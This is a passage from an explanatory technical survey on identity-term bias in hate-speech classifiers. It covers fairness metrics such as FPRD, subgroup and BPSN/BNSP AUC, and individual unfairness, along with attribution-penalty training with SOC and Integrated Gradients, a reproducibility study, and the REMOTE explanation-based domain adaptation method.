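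Accuracy on a group of harmless comments is 100% minus the false positive rate, and accuracy on a group of toxic comments is recall. A classifier that flags everything or nothing therefore has a worst-group accuracy of zero, even though its FPRD is also zero, the best possible score. A classifier that flagged nothing would classify 92% of the full 1.8 million comments correctly, since 8% are toxic. After ordinary training, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, reached an average accuracy of 92.2% but only 56.0% on the worst group.

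*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) still reports worst-group accuracy over the same 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Changes in the other 15 groups don't affect this score unless one of them becomes the worst. If the worst group consists of toxic comments that the classifier misses, a higher score could come with more false positives. The score is also unstable because the worst group is small. Its standard deviation between training runs was 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for average accuracy.

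Real comments about different groups also differ in length, topic and tone, so a low score doesn't prove that the identity term caused the errors. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) cautions that the toxicity labels "can themselves be biased", so a classifier could score well by repeating the annotators' mistakes.

### Measures without a threshold

Error rates depend on the threshold a platform chooses. Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures based on AUC, which doesn't require a threshold. For each group, they divide the test set into four parts. D_g⁺ and D_g⁻ are the toxic and harmless comments that mention the group, and D⁺ and D⁻ are the toxic and harmless comments in the rest of the data, called the background.

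- Subgroup AUC = AUC(D_g⁻ + D_g⁺)
- BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + D_g⁻)
- BNSP AUC = AUC(D⁻ + D_g⁺)

The BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment from the background scores higher than a random harmless comment about the group. Suppose two harmless comments about gay people score 0.2 and 0.6, and two toxic comments about other topics score 0.5 and 0.9. Of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment, only 0.5 and 0.6 are in the wrong order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. A low value means that many thresholds will produce false positives for the group. A low BNSP AUC means that the classifier will tend to miss abuse that mentions the group.

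The first public version of Perspective's toxicity model shows why subgroup AUC is not enough. On the template sentences with "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it separated the toxic ones from the harmless ones almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group more often than not.

In the sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless text, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.91. Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences containing the word with other harmless sentences. Those with "homosexual" scored higher in practically every pair in the first version, and still did in about 95% of pairs in the sixth. This comparison depends only on which score is higher, so the gap may have become much smaller. Still, even when the BPSN AUC is good, a word can raise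 the score of nearly every sentence containing it.

The same study gives a reason to distrust templates. The model did worst on much the same groups in real comments as in templates, but its results on real comments were lower and varied more between groups. Between the two versions, the model improved clearly on real comments under 100 characters but much less on the whole set. Jigsaw had added most of the new training text at short lengths, where the imbalance was greatest. A test of short sentences would have shown the improvement but not how little it helped with longer comments.

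Three numbers for each group are awkward to report, so *HateXplain* (2020) combines the values m₁ to m_N for N groups with a generalised mean, ((1/N) Σ mᵢᵖ)^(1/p). A negative p gives more weight to the groups with the lowest values. If two groups have AUCs of 0.95 and 0.55, the ordinary mean is 0.75, but with p = −5 the result is 0.62. Dixon and colleagues had earlier proposed a single figure for each group, pinned AUC, calculated on comments about the group mixed with an equal number from the whole dataset. Borkan and colleagues moved away from it because it also changes with how common toxicity is in each group, though the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) still lists it as a way to rank groups by bias.

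### Comparing groups and swapping them

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, compare the groups within one category, such as Christians, Muslims and Jews:

Disp_FPR = Σ |FPR_g − mean FPR|, summed over the groups g in the category

The disparity adds up how far each group's rate is from the mean of the groups' rates. For groups with rates of 30%, 12% and 6%, the mean is 16%, and the disparity is 14 + 4 + 10 = 28 points. With two groups, the disparity equals the difference between their rates. Disp_FNR is the same sum for false negative rates. Wang and colleagues test the same number of texts about each group, but the texts differ from group to group.

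Their measure of individual unfairness keeps the text the same and swaps the group:

IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

Here f is the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original text x. The average covers every version x′ that replaces the original group with another from the category. A model's score is its mean IU over the test texts.

Of the measures here that work on real posts, individual unfairness comes closest to measuring reliance, because the rest of the text stays fixed when the identity term changes. But it doesn't use the correct labels, so a classifier that gave every text the same score would get a perfect zero. It also averages the scores of the alternative versions before taking the difference, which can hide large changes. Suppose a model gives a text about Muslims a 60% probability of being hateful, the Christian version 40% and the Jewish version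 80%. The two alternatives average 60%, so the individual unfairness is zero.

### Why FPRD is hard to interpret

FPRD is a sum, so it grows with the number of terms. If the rate for each of 50 terms is 2 points from the overall rate, the FPRD is 100. The classifier with rates of 30%, 12% and 6% has an FPRD of only 26, although it flags harmless texts with "gay" three times as often as harmless texts in general. Dividing by the number of terms gives averages of 2 and 8.7 points, which is a more sensible comparison.

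Papers report these totals in different units. Dixon and colleagues gave their original model a total of 74.13, which Zhang and colleagues reprint as 7.413. If the rates are fractions between 0 and 1, a single model's total for 50 equally common terms can't exceed 25, so 74.13 may be a total over the ten times Dixon and colleagues trained each model. *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same templates and reports values from 0.5 to 333.3, which must be in percentage points. Percentage changes within each paper can safely be compared across papers, unlike the totals themselves.

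A more serious weakness, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that FPRD is zero for a classifier that flags everything or nothing. FPRD also tends to shrink whenever the overall false positive rate does. In one of their experiments, reweighting the training data cut FPRD from 3.088 to 0.085 and the overall false positive rate on the templates from 3.5% to 0.1%, both falls of 97%. The new classifier was better, and it also missed slightly fewer toxic sentences, but the few false positives that remained could have been just as concentrated on words like "gay" as before.

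FPRD can also fall because a classifier gets worse. Suppose the classifier in the three-term example starts to flag more harmless texts without identity terms, which raises the overall false positive rate from 10% to 12%. The gaps become 18, 0 and 6 points, and the FPRD drops from 26 to 24, although the false positive rate for each term is unchanged. An FPRD therefore means little without the overall false positive rate and recall.

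Computing FPRD on posts from the corpus itself avoids artificial sentences but leaves few examples of each term. Suppose there are 10 terms with 20 harmless posts each, and a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts whatever term they contain. By chance alone, the measured rate for each term will be off by about 5 points on average. Added up over the 10 terms, these errors give an FPRD of around 51, even though the classifier treats every term alike. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) therefore consider their results within the corpus less reliable than those on templates and news.

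Larger datasets can still contain few comments about a particular group. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tested models on 20,000 of the comments that Borkan and colleagues released. Only 146 of these counted as mentioning Black people and 83 as mentioning Jews. Surana left out groups with fewer than 50 comments and resampled the test data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty of each result.

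The template set is large enough to avoid most of this sampling noise, but results on it can still differ widely between similar models. Yao and colleagues adapted a BERT model and a RoBERTa model, a close relative of BERT, to Gab with the same method and data. The two models had similar F1 scores on Gab, 41.8% for BERT and 42.2% for RoBERTa, but their FPRDs on the template set were 102.2 and 292.7.

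### When the measures disagree

Some disagreements between these measures are probably noise. Jin and colleagues tried erasing a pre-trained model's information about identity terms before training it on Stormfront. FPRD on the templates improved from 11.5 to 8.2, but accuracy on New York Times text fell from 73.1% to 70.2%. The unmodified model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

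The disagreement is larger in Wang and colleagues' results. They trained one BERT model normally and another on data that also included copies of the texts with the groups swapped. The table gives their results for race, which covers Black and white people.

| | Ordinary training | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| Disparity in false positive rate | 0.50 | 5.88 |
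| Disparity in false negative rate | 10.04 | 18.45 |

Training on the swapped copies reduced individual unfairness by 84% but increased both disparities. The gap between the groups in the share of hate that the model missed grew from 10 to 18 points. These results can both be correct because the measures compare different things. Individual unfairness compares two versions of the same post, and the copies trained the model to give both versions similar scores. The disparities compare real posts about Black people with real posts about white people, which differ in more than the identity term. If the model came to depend more on other words that are more common in posts about one group, its errors could become more unequal between the groups even as it responded less to the identity term.

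Surana found that measures using the same comments disagreed. Giving rare groups more weight in training made the model rank harmless comments about white people better (BPSN AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.884) but toxic ones worse (BNSP AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.830). At a threshold of 0.5, the difference in error rate between comments about white people and the background grew from 19.9 to 21.7 points.

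After the refinement, the average score of harmless comments about white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. A platform that deleted every comment scoring above 0.9 would therefore have removed about twenty times as many of these harmless comments after the refinement as before it.

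## Penalizing attributions on identity terms during training

Error rates and identity swaps can reveal the shortcut once a classifier has learned it. Explanation regularization tries to suppress it during training. At each training step, this method estimates how much an identity term contributed to the classifier's score and adds a penalty to the loss if that contribution is far from zero. A word's estimated contribution is called its feature attribution. There are several ways to calculate it, and the choice affects what the classifier learns.

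### How to score one word

The simplest method, occlusion, hides a word and records how much the score changes:

φ(w) = s(x) − s(x \ w)

Here s(x) is the score of the text x, and x \ w is the same text with the word w replaced by an empty padding token. Kennedy and colleagues define s as the classifier's raw output for "hate" minus its raw output for "non-hate". A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of hate, and higher scores correspond to higher probabilities.

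Suppose a classifier's raw outputs for "My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner" are 1.1 for hate and 0.3 for non-hate. Their difference, s, is 0.8, which corresponds to a 69% probability of hate. Hiding "Muslim" lowers s to −2.2, or 10%, so the identity term causes the false alarm, and its attribution is 0.8 − (−2.2) = 3.0. Hiding "dinner" instead raises s to 0.9, so its attribution is −0.1.

An occlusion score also depends on the surrounding words. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting" in a film review. Hiding "interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word. Similarly, hiding "Muslims" in HateCheck's sentence "Muslims belong in a zoo" removes the hate, so even a perfect classifier would give the word a high attribution. Penalizing that attribution would discourage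 the classifier from using a word it needs.

Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), the method Jin and colleagues propose, replaces the neighbouring words before it hides the word:

φ(w) = E[s(x̂) − s(x̂ \ w)]

In this formula, x̂ is the text after a language model has replaced the words around w, and E is the average over many such samples. Suppose hiding "Muslims" lowers s by 5 in the zoo sentence, but by only 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in three versions with other surrounding words, such as "Muslims live in a town". The SOC score is then their average, 1. This score leaves out most of the effect of combining "Muslims" with "zoo" and keeps the word's average contribution, which is closer to the shortcut.

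The replacement words around an identity term are not always neutral. Jin and colleagues train the language model that generates these words on the same data as the classifier. If that data came from a hateful forum, the model would often put hostile words next to "Muslims", and the average would still include some of the legitimate effect.

Integrated Gradients uses slopes instead of hiding words. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the method asks how the output f changes as these numbers move from an uninformative baseline x′ to their actual values x:

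IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The attribution of a word is the sum over its numbers. The attributions of all the words add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output.

A model with one input shows why the method follows the whole path. Let f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(6x − 3)), where x is 1 if the identity term is present and 0 if it is absent. The term raises the output from 0.05 to 0.95. But the curve has flattened at x = 1, where its slope is only 0.27, so that slope alone would greatly understate the term's importance. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives the full increase of about 0.9.

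### From explaining a model to correcting it

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, were among the first to build attributions into the training loss. They penalized the gradient of the model's output with respect to any input that a person had marked as irrelevant. In one experiment, they added a grey square to images of handwritten digits. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained without the penalty classified 55% of the test images correctly. Penalizing reliance on the square raised accuracy to about 96%, the level the same network reached on unaltered digits.

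The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Developers usually pick the setting that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, the most accurate setting may preserve it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising the penalty until it is about as large as the ordinary loss. With a much larger penalty, their network did no better than guessing. On artificial images that the network could classify by either of two rules, it used a mixture of the penalised rule and the other one across a wide range of penalty strengths.

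In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments and penalised the square of each identity term's Integrated Gradients score. The toxicity score of "I am gay" fell from 0.915 to 0.141, while that of "I am straight" rose from 0.085 to 0.144. On template sentences, the false positive rate difference (FPRD) fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and AUC rose from 0.885 to 0.952.

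The effect on real comments was much smaller. Among test comments with identity terms, the share the network wrongly flagged fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, and F1 rose from 69.2% to 69.7%. The near-perfect FPRD is therefore a poor guide to how much difference a moderator would notice.

Liu and Avci also applied the penalty to a network that had already finished training. Two more passes through the data brought its FPRD to 0.00, but F1 on the whole test set fell from 72.8% to 72.0%. They acknowledge that somebody has to write the list of terms, and that the network learns to disregard a listed term even when a writer uses it as an insult. Their method took 30 minutes, while ordinary training took one.

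### One training step

Kennedy and colleagues brought the penalty to BERT, with SOC as the attribution:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the ordinary classification loss, the sum covers every listed identity term in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

Each training step on the Gab data starts with a batch of 32 posts. The program calculates the ordinary loss, in which a hateful post counts ten times as much as a harmless one. For each listed identity term it finds in the batch, it draws five samples of neighbouring words from a window of five, scores each version with the term present and with it hidden, and averages the differences.

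Suppose the dinner sentence is in the batch and the average for "Muslim" is 2.0. The sentence is harmless but scores 69%, so its ordinary loss is 1.17. With α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × 2.0² = 0.4, and with α = 1 it is 4.0. The program calculates how each weight in the network affects the sum of the loss and the penalty, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that sum. Any change that lowers the sentence's score reduces the ordinary loss. The penalty specifically reduces the contribution of "Muslim", even in hateful posts.

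Because the penalty squares the attribution, a small attribution costs almost nothing. Reducing it from 0.2 to zero saves only 0.04 even at α = 1, so training will usually leave some of it in place if the term helps to predict the labels. The invented corpus of 10,000 posts, in which an identity term appears in 100 hateful and 100 harmless posts, makes this concrete. In a logistic model, the occlusion score of a term is simply its weight. Minimising the penalised loss gives these results:

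| α | Weight of the term | Factor by which it multiplies the odds of hate | Score with the term | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.56 | 13 | 50% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 3.7 | 24% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 9.6% | 8.0% |

If a platform flagged posts that scored above 25%, a penalty of α = 0.1 would eliminate all false positives on posts with the term. But much of the classifier's reliance on the term would remain, since the term would still almost quadruple the predicted odds of hate.

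### Results on Gab and Stormfront

Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,353 Gab posts (2,027 hateful) and, separately, on 7,896 Stormfront sentences (1,059 hateful). The penalty covered 25 terms on Gab and 10 on Stormfront. They compared their penalty with word removal, which deletes the listed terms from both the training and test texts, and with a penalty on plain occlusion. They tested each model on posts from the same site and on their New York Times documents. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 10 runs for BERT trained on Gab.

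| Training | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.9 ± 1.7 | 66.8 ± 7.0 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 |
| Word removal | 67.6 ± 2.8 | 60.1 ± 6.6 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 ± 1.8 | 69.7 ± 3.6 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 ± 2.5 | 69.0 ± 3.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 |
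| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 ± 3.1 | 69.4 ± 3.8 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 |

The stronger SOC penalty cut the share of news documents that the classifier wrongly flagged from 22.2% to 9.9%. Word removal did about as well on the news text but missed more of the hate on Gab, as one would expect if identity terms are often necessary for recognising hate. The bag-of-words model showed the same trade-off. Deleting all 25 terms raised its accuracy on news text from 75.6% to 89.7% but lowered its F1 from 59.6% to 53.4%.

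The milder penalty gave the best F1, but its advantage over ordinary training is small enough to be chance. Its average gain on news text is more convincing, though a developer who trains only one model may not see it. If the runs are normally distributed, an ordinary model would beat one trained with the milder penalty on news text about one time in five, compared with about one time in eighty at α = 1. A developer who chose α by its F1 on Gab would pick the milder penalty and get less than half of the possible improvement on news text, which is the problem Ross and colleagues warned about.

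The average precision and recall imply that at α = 1 the false positive rate on harmless Gab posts rose from roughly 9% to 12%, while the rate on news text fell by more than half. The gain on news text therefore doesn't seem to come from flagging less of everything. The penalty reduced false positives on news articles that mention the groups, but apparently increased them on other kinds of harmless posts.

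With the 25 terms removed from its input, the word-removal classifier still flagged 10.2% of the news documents. This is a rough estimate of how many a classifier would flag for reasons other than those terms. The classifier with the stronger SOC penalty flagged about as many, so the terms may account for few of its remaining errors. The comparison is not conclusive, because a classifier trained without "Muslim" may rely more on related words such as "mosques".

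There was less room for improvement on Stormfront, where ordinary BERT already classified 92.3% of the news documents correctly. The SOC penalty raised this to 93.9% at α = 0.1 and 95.4% at α = 1, while F1 stayed at about 55%.

The penalty did not reliably help on other hateful forums either. When Kennedy and colleagues tested models trained on Gab on Stormfront data, the stronger penalty lowered F1 from 42.8% to 39.2%. When they tested models trained on Stormfront on Gab data, F1 rose from 53.8% to 56.8%, but this difference was within the spread between runs. Bose and colleagues later retested the method across other corpora.

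The extra calculations slowed training. One pass through the Gab data took 5 minutes with ordinary training, under 13 with the occlusion penalty and nearly 20 with SOC.

### Which words replaced the identity terms

To see what the Gab classifier relied on after training with the penalty, Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average SOC score in the test posts. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places from 20th, "homosexuality" fell 1,368 places, "islam" 882 and "jews" 773. "Mexican", also on the list, fell only 51 places from 18th, which left it among the 100 words most strongly associated with hate.

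Some of the words that entered the top 20 are plausible signs of dehumanising language, including "infection", "poisoned" and "rotting". Others are harder to explain, such as "stayed", which climbed 5,606 places to 19th, and "alive", which climbed 1,013 to 7th. These words may be rare and so have unreliable averages, or the classifier may have learned new spurious cues.

The penalty also affected words outside the list. It helpfully lowered "mosques" by 260 places and "muhammad" by 635, but it also lowered two forms of a slur against Jews by 90 and 190 places, which is undesirable. The classifier seems to represent related words in similar ways, so reducing the influence of one can weaken the others, whether or not they are good evidence of hate speech.

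### What a second team found

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran much of the study with the original code. They concluded that the Stormfront claims held up but the claim about recall on Gab did not, though their results seem to support almost the opposite conclusion.

Trained on Stormfront, their ordinary BERT classified 91.9% of the news documents correctly, compared with 90.9% for BERT with the SOC penalty at α = 1. F1 hardly changed. The scores are close to the original ones, but the penalty did not improve accuracy on news text as it had originally.

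In Purohit and colleagues' rerun on Gab, nearly every method scored lower than in the original, with an F1 of 60.1% for ordinary BERT instead of 67.9%. But the differences between methods were similar. The SOC penalty at α = 0.1 raised both F1 and accuracy on news text by 4.1 points, compared with 1.6 and 5.4 points in the original. Kennedy and colleagues had claimed that SOC's main advantage over word removal was higher recall. In the rerun, recall was 66.2% with SOC and 56.0% with word removal, a slightly larger gap than in the original. Purohit and colleagues apparently rejected the claim because the absolute scores were lower.

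They did not run α = 1 on Gab, so the largest improvement in the original study remains unconfirmed. They also added a Twitter dataset, on which the SOC penalty at α = 1 raised F1 from 51.6% to 66.4%. This is a surprisingly large gain for a method meant to remove a shortcut. They did not test the Twitter models on news text, so it is unclear whether the gain had anything to do with reliance on identity terms.

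### Reliance that the penalty can miss

The drop in word ranks is weak evidence that the shortcut has gone, because Kennedy and colleagues measured it with SOC, the same score they had trained the classifier to reduce. A low SOC score after training shows that the optimisation worked, but the classifier may still treat the groups differently.

The penalty can be zero even when the classifier still relies on an identity term, because SOC averages the differences in s before the penalty squares them. If "Muslim" raises s by 3 among half the neighbours and lowers it by 3 among the other half, the average is zero and so is the penalty. This is useful because it lets the classifier use the term in context, but the contexts in which the term raises the score need not be hateful.

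Wang and colleagues, who had compared fairness measures on BERT, also tested whether attributions could still identify unfair predictions after training with a penalty. For each attribution method, they measured how well the scores for identity terms correlated with individual unfairness, which is how much a prediction changes when identity terms are swapped. After training with a penalty on attention weights, which describe how strongly the network draws on each word, those weights were much worse at identifying unfair predictions, but occlusion remained useful. An auditor should therefore at least use a different attribution method from the one penalized, though a low attribution from any method is still indirect evidence.

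Their direct measurements show that much of the reliance can remain. When they penalised the Integrated Gradients scores of race terms, individual unfairness fell by only a fifth at best, from 3.64 to 2.90. The gap between Black and white people in the share of toxic comments missed fell much further, from 8.85 to 2.14. But the gap in false positive rates grew from 1.04 to 3.34, even though they had chosen the strength of the penalty partly to keep that gap small. These figures are averages over three runs.

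Penalizing an attribution that takes less compute, which multiplies each input by its gradient, worked better and left an individual unfairness of 1.47. Combining this penalty with training on copies of the texts with the groups swapped reduced individual unfairness to 0.001. That would be close to eliminating it, but Wang and colleagues don't report the combined models' accuracy, so such a low figure is hard to interpret.

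Another limit is the word list Kennedy and colleagues used, which reflects what their bag-of-words model had learned from Gab. It includes "muslim", "gay" and "mexican" but not "immigrants", "asian" or "disabled". Every news document contains a word from the same list, so accuracy on the news text doesn't measure how the classifier treats groups missing from the list.

Penalising some words may also reduce a classifier's reliance on related words. Wang and colleagues penalised only a handful of pronouns, such as "he" and "her", and measured the effect with a vocabulary of 222 words for each gender. The results were nearly as good as with the full list. "Mosques" and "muhammad" also fell in the Gab ranking, which suggests the same effect. But pronouns are extremely common and closely related to the other gendered words. A penalty on "Muslim" may do little to reduce reliance on "Sikh" or "refugee",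 which appear in different contexts.

Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *XMD*, try to make it easier to find the words that matter. Their program lists the words with the highest average attributions, and a user clicks on those the classifier should ignore. The program then retrains the classifier with an attribution target of zero for those words. This replaces a fixed list with one based on the classifier's behaviour, but a person still has to recognise the problem.

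Lee and colleagues simulated a user who removed the group identifiers from a model trained on Stormfront, then measured its accuracy on three other hate speech datasets. The results depended on which texts the penalty covered. When it applied only to texts the model had misclassified, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 67.9% on Gab but fell from 88.2% to 86.3% on another dataset. When it applied only to correctly classified texts, accuracy on Gab fell to 62.3%. They did not measure errors on harmless texts about the groups, and they caution that a model trained with such a penalty may still contain hidden biased patterns.

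### Training on human reasons

Developers can train a classifier on the words that people considered important instead of listing words to ignore. HateXplain's annotators marked the words that justified their label in each offensive or hateful post, and researchers call these marked words a rationale. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for the distance between these rationales and BERT's attention weights.

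As intended, the penalty increased the overlap between the attention weights and the human rationales, from 0.02 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. But performance on texts about identity groups hardly changed. Subgroup AUC, which measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless posts that mention a group, stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 across all the penalty strengths that Eilertsen and colleagues tried. The plain BERT model from the original HateXplain study scored higher, at 0.762, though differences in training may explain the gap.

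BPSN AUC, the measure most relevant to false positives on identity terms, was 0.718, compared with 0.709 for plain BERT. BNSP AUC rose from 0.757 to 0.835, so the classifier got better at recognising abuse that mentions a group.

The design of the penalty may explain this pattern. It covers the attention weights of only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights, so the rest of the network can still use the shortcut. The rationales also often include the identity term. For a post that compares refugees to rabid foxes, the annotators reasonably marked "refugees" along with "rabid" and "foxes". The penalty therefore trains the classifier to attend to "refugees" in attacks, and because it applies only to offensive and hateful posts, it does not constrain the classifier's attention in the harmless posts where the false positives occur.

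## Refining a trained model for a new domain

Penalising attributions during training requires the original training data, and many organisations don't have it. They download a finished classifier from a public repository and run it on their own text, while the developer keeps the data private. Researchers call the finished classifier the source model and the new kind of text the target domain.

A classifier is usually less accurate in a new domain than in the one it was trained on. Yao and colleagues trained BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, on HatEval, a collection of tweets about women and immigrants. The model's F1 was 63.7% on other tweets from HatEval but 31.4% on posts from Gab.

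Unlabelled target text alone doesn't seem to be enough to recover the loss. Yao and colleagues tried an adaptation method that uses only such text, and the F1 on Gab of a model trained on Stormfront fell from 42.1% to 28.8%, although the method came from image recognition. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained BERT on its own confident predictions for target posts, and average AUC over six pairs of datasets fell from 0.672 to 0.647. This kind of training turns confident mistakes into labels, so it can reinforce a shortcut.

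Somebody therefore has to add information about the new domain, usually by labeling target posts and fine-tuning the model on them. In REMOTE, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2021, people instead look at the source model's attributions and describe what is wrong with them.

### From a heat-map to a rule

The source model first classifies a random sample of target posts. A program calculates each word's attribution with Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) and displays the attributions as a heat-map, with the words that push the score towards hate in red. An annotator reads and labels the post, which took 12 seconds on average, then checks the heat-map, which took another 5 seconds. If a word's colour looks wrong, the annotator writes an explanation, which took 25 seconds.

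Three computer science graduate students labelled 285 posts and wrote 40 explanations in 94 minutes for the move from Stormfront to Gab. For the move from HatEval to Gab, they labelled 212 posts and wrote 34 explanations in 80 minutes.

An explanation describes a pattern, gives the post's label and advises which scores to raise or lower. Suppose the source model correctly flags "Immigrants are parasites", but the heat-map shows that "immigrants" contributes most of the score and "parasites" very little. The annotator could write:

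- X is "immigrants". Y is "parasites". X comes before Y, with at most one word between them.
- The label is hateful.
- Decrease the attribution of X. Increase the attribution of Y.

A parser turns each explanation into a logical rule, which applies the label and the advice to any post that contains X and Y in the stated relation. The parser recognizes 301 common expressions, such as "directly after" and "negative word". It parsed about 85% of the explanations correctly at the first attempt, and the researchers extended its vocabulary until it handled the rest. The program discards any rule that doesn't match the post that the explanation was written about.

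### Applying the rule to other posts

Forty explanations would have little effect if each applied to only one post, so the program searches the unlabelled target text for more posts that fit. Strict matching accepts only posts that meet every condition in the rule. Soft matching also accepts words with similar meanings and distances somewhat over the limit. In one film review example, a rule about "more distressing than attractive" also matched "more depressing than entertaining".

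If two words are further apart than the rule allows, soft matching gives the distance a score between 0 and 1:

z = max(1 − ¼ × ((d − d_ref) / (d_ref + 1))², 0)

Here d is the number of words between X and Y in the new post, and d_ref is the limit in the rule. "Refugees here are just parasites" has three words between the two terms, and the limit is one, so z = 1 − ¼ × (2/2)² = 0.75. Suppose the similarity between "refugees" and "immigrants" scores 0.9. The program combines two conditions by adding their scores and subtracting 1, which gives 0.65. Yao and colleagues required at least 0.55 for rules written for the HatEval model and 0.7 for the Stormfront model, so the rule would match this post in the HatEval experiment but not in the Stormfront one.

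The 40 Stormfront explanations matched 237 Gab posts strictly and 278 softly. The assigned labels were correct for 71.7% of the strict matches and 65.8% of the soft ones. Because wrong labels hurt the model, Yao and colleagues usually took labels only from strict matches and took the advice on scores from soft ones.

All the rules in the main experiments labelled posts as hateful, so the model also needed harmless examples. The researchers added 1,600 random Gab posts in the Stormfront experiment and 1,400 in the HatEval one, and treated them all as harmless. Given the mix of posts in the corpus, roughly one in eleven of these added posts was probably hateful.

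### Correcting how words combine

REMOTE then trains the source model further with this loss:

L = L′ + α(L_attr + L_inter)

L′ is the ordinary classification loss on the matched labels. L_attr is the sum of the squared differences between the attributions and their targets, which are 0 if the advice was to decrease the attribution and 1 if it was to increase it. Suppose the advice was to decrease the attribution of "refugees" and increase that of "parasites". If their attributions for the hateful class are 0.6 and 0.1, that class adds (0.6 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.17 to L_attr. A penalty on a fixed word list can only push attributions towards zero, and it does so in every post that contains a listed word. REMOTE can also strengthen good evidence, and it changes the scores only in posts that match a rule.

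L_inter does the same for interactions between words. The interaction between two words p and q is

I(p, q) = φ(p) − φ₋q(p)

where φ(p) is the attribution of p in the full text and φ₋q(p) is its attribution when q is hidden. It measures how far the contribution of one word depends on the presence of the other. The table shows why this matters, with invented probabilities of hate from two classifiers.

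| Text | Classifier with the shortcut | Classifier that uses context |
|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are parasites" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "Immigrants" hidden | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Parasites" hidden | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Both words hidden | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Hiding "immigrants" lowers both classifiers' scores from 0.9 to 0.3, so plain occlusion gives the word an attribution of 0.6 in each. With "parasites" already hidden, hiding "immigrants" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2 in the classifier with the shortcut, so the word still contributes 0.6 and the interaction is 0. In the other classifier, the score stays at 0.1, so the word contributes 0 and the interaction is 0.6. A penalty on the attribution alone would be the same for both classifiers, although only the one with the shortcut flags harmless posts about immigrants. SOC reduces this problem by varying the surrounding words, but advice on interactions addresses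 it directly.

### The gain in accuracy

Yao and colleagues compared REMOTE with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled Gab posts. They fine-tuned one version on only as many labels as annotators could supply in the time the explanations had taken (394 for HatEval and 464 for Stormfront), and another on all 22,132 labelled posts in the Gab training set. They also tested REMOTE with the advice alone, without the labels from the rules. The false positive rate difference (FPRD) is measured on the template sentences of Dixon and colleagues, and lower values are better.

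| | BERT-Large, HatEval to Gab | BERT-Large, Stormfront to Gab | RoBERTa, HatEval to Gab | RoBERTa, Stormfront to Gab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | F1 31.4%, FPRD 124.3 | F1 41.9%, FPRD 17.1 | F1 30.9%, FPRD 61.6 | F1 39.6%, FPRD 43.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 394 or 464 labels | F1 40.7%, FPRD 175.1 | F1 45.0%, FPRD 24.3 | F1 40.8%, FPRD 185.2 | F1 40.3%, FPRD 20.7 |
| Fine-tuned on all labels | F1 52.5%, FPRD 98.0 | F1 53.8%, FPRD 142.3 | F1 50.6%, FPRD 263.2 | F1 50.5%, FPRD 294.0 |
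| REMOTE, advice only | F1 37.5%, FPRD 55.5 | F1 45.7%, FPRD 0.5 | F1 40.5%, FPRD 15.9 | F1 40.9%, FPRD 36.7 |
| REMOTE, advice and labels | F1 46.1%, FPRD 15.3 | F1 52.2%, FPRD 10.0 | F1 44.7%, FPRD 97.8 | F1 50.1%, FPRD 77.5 |

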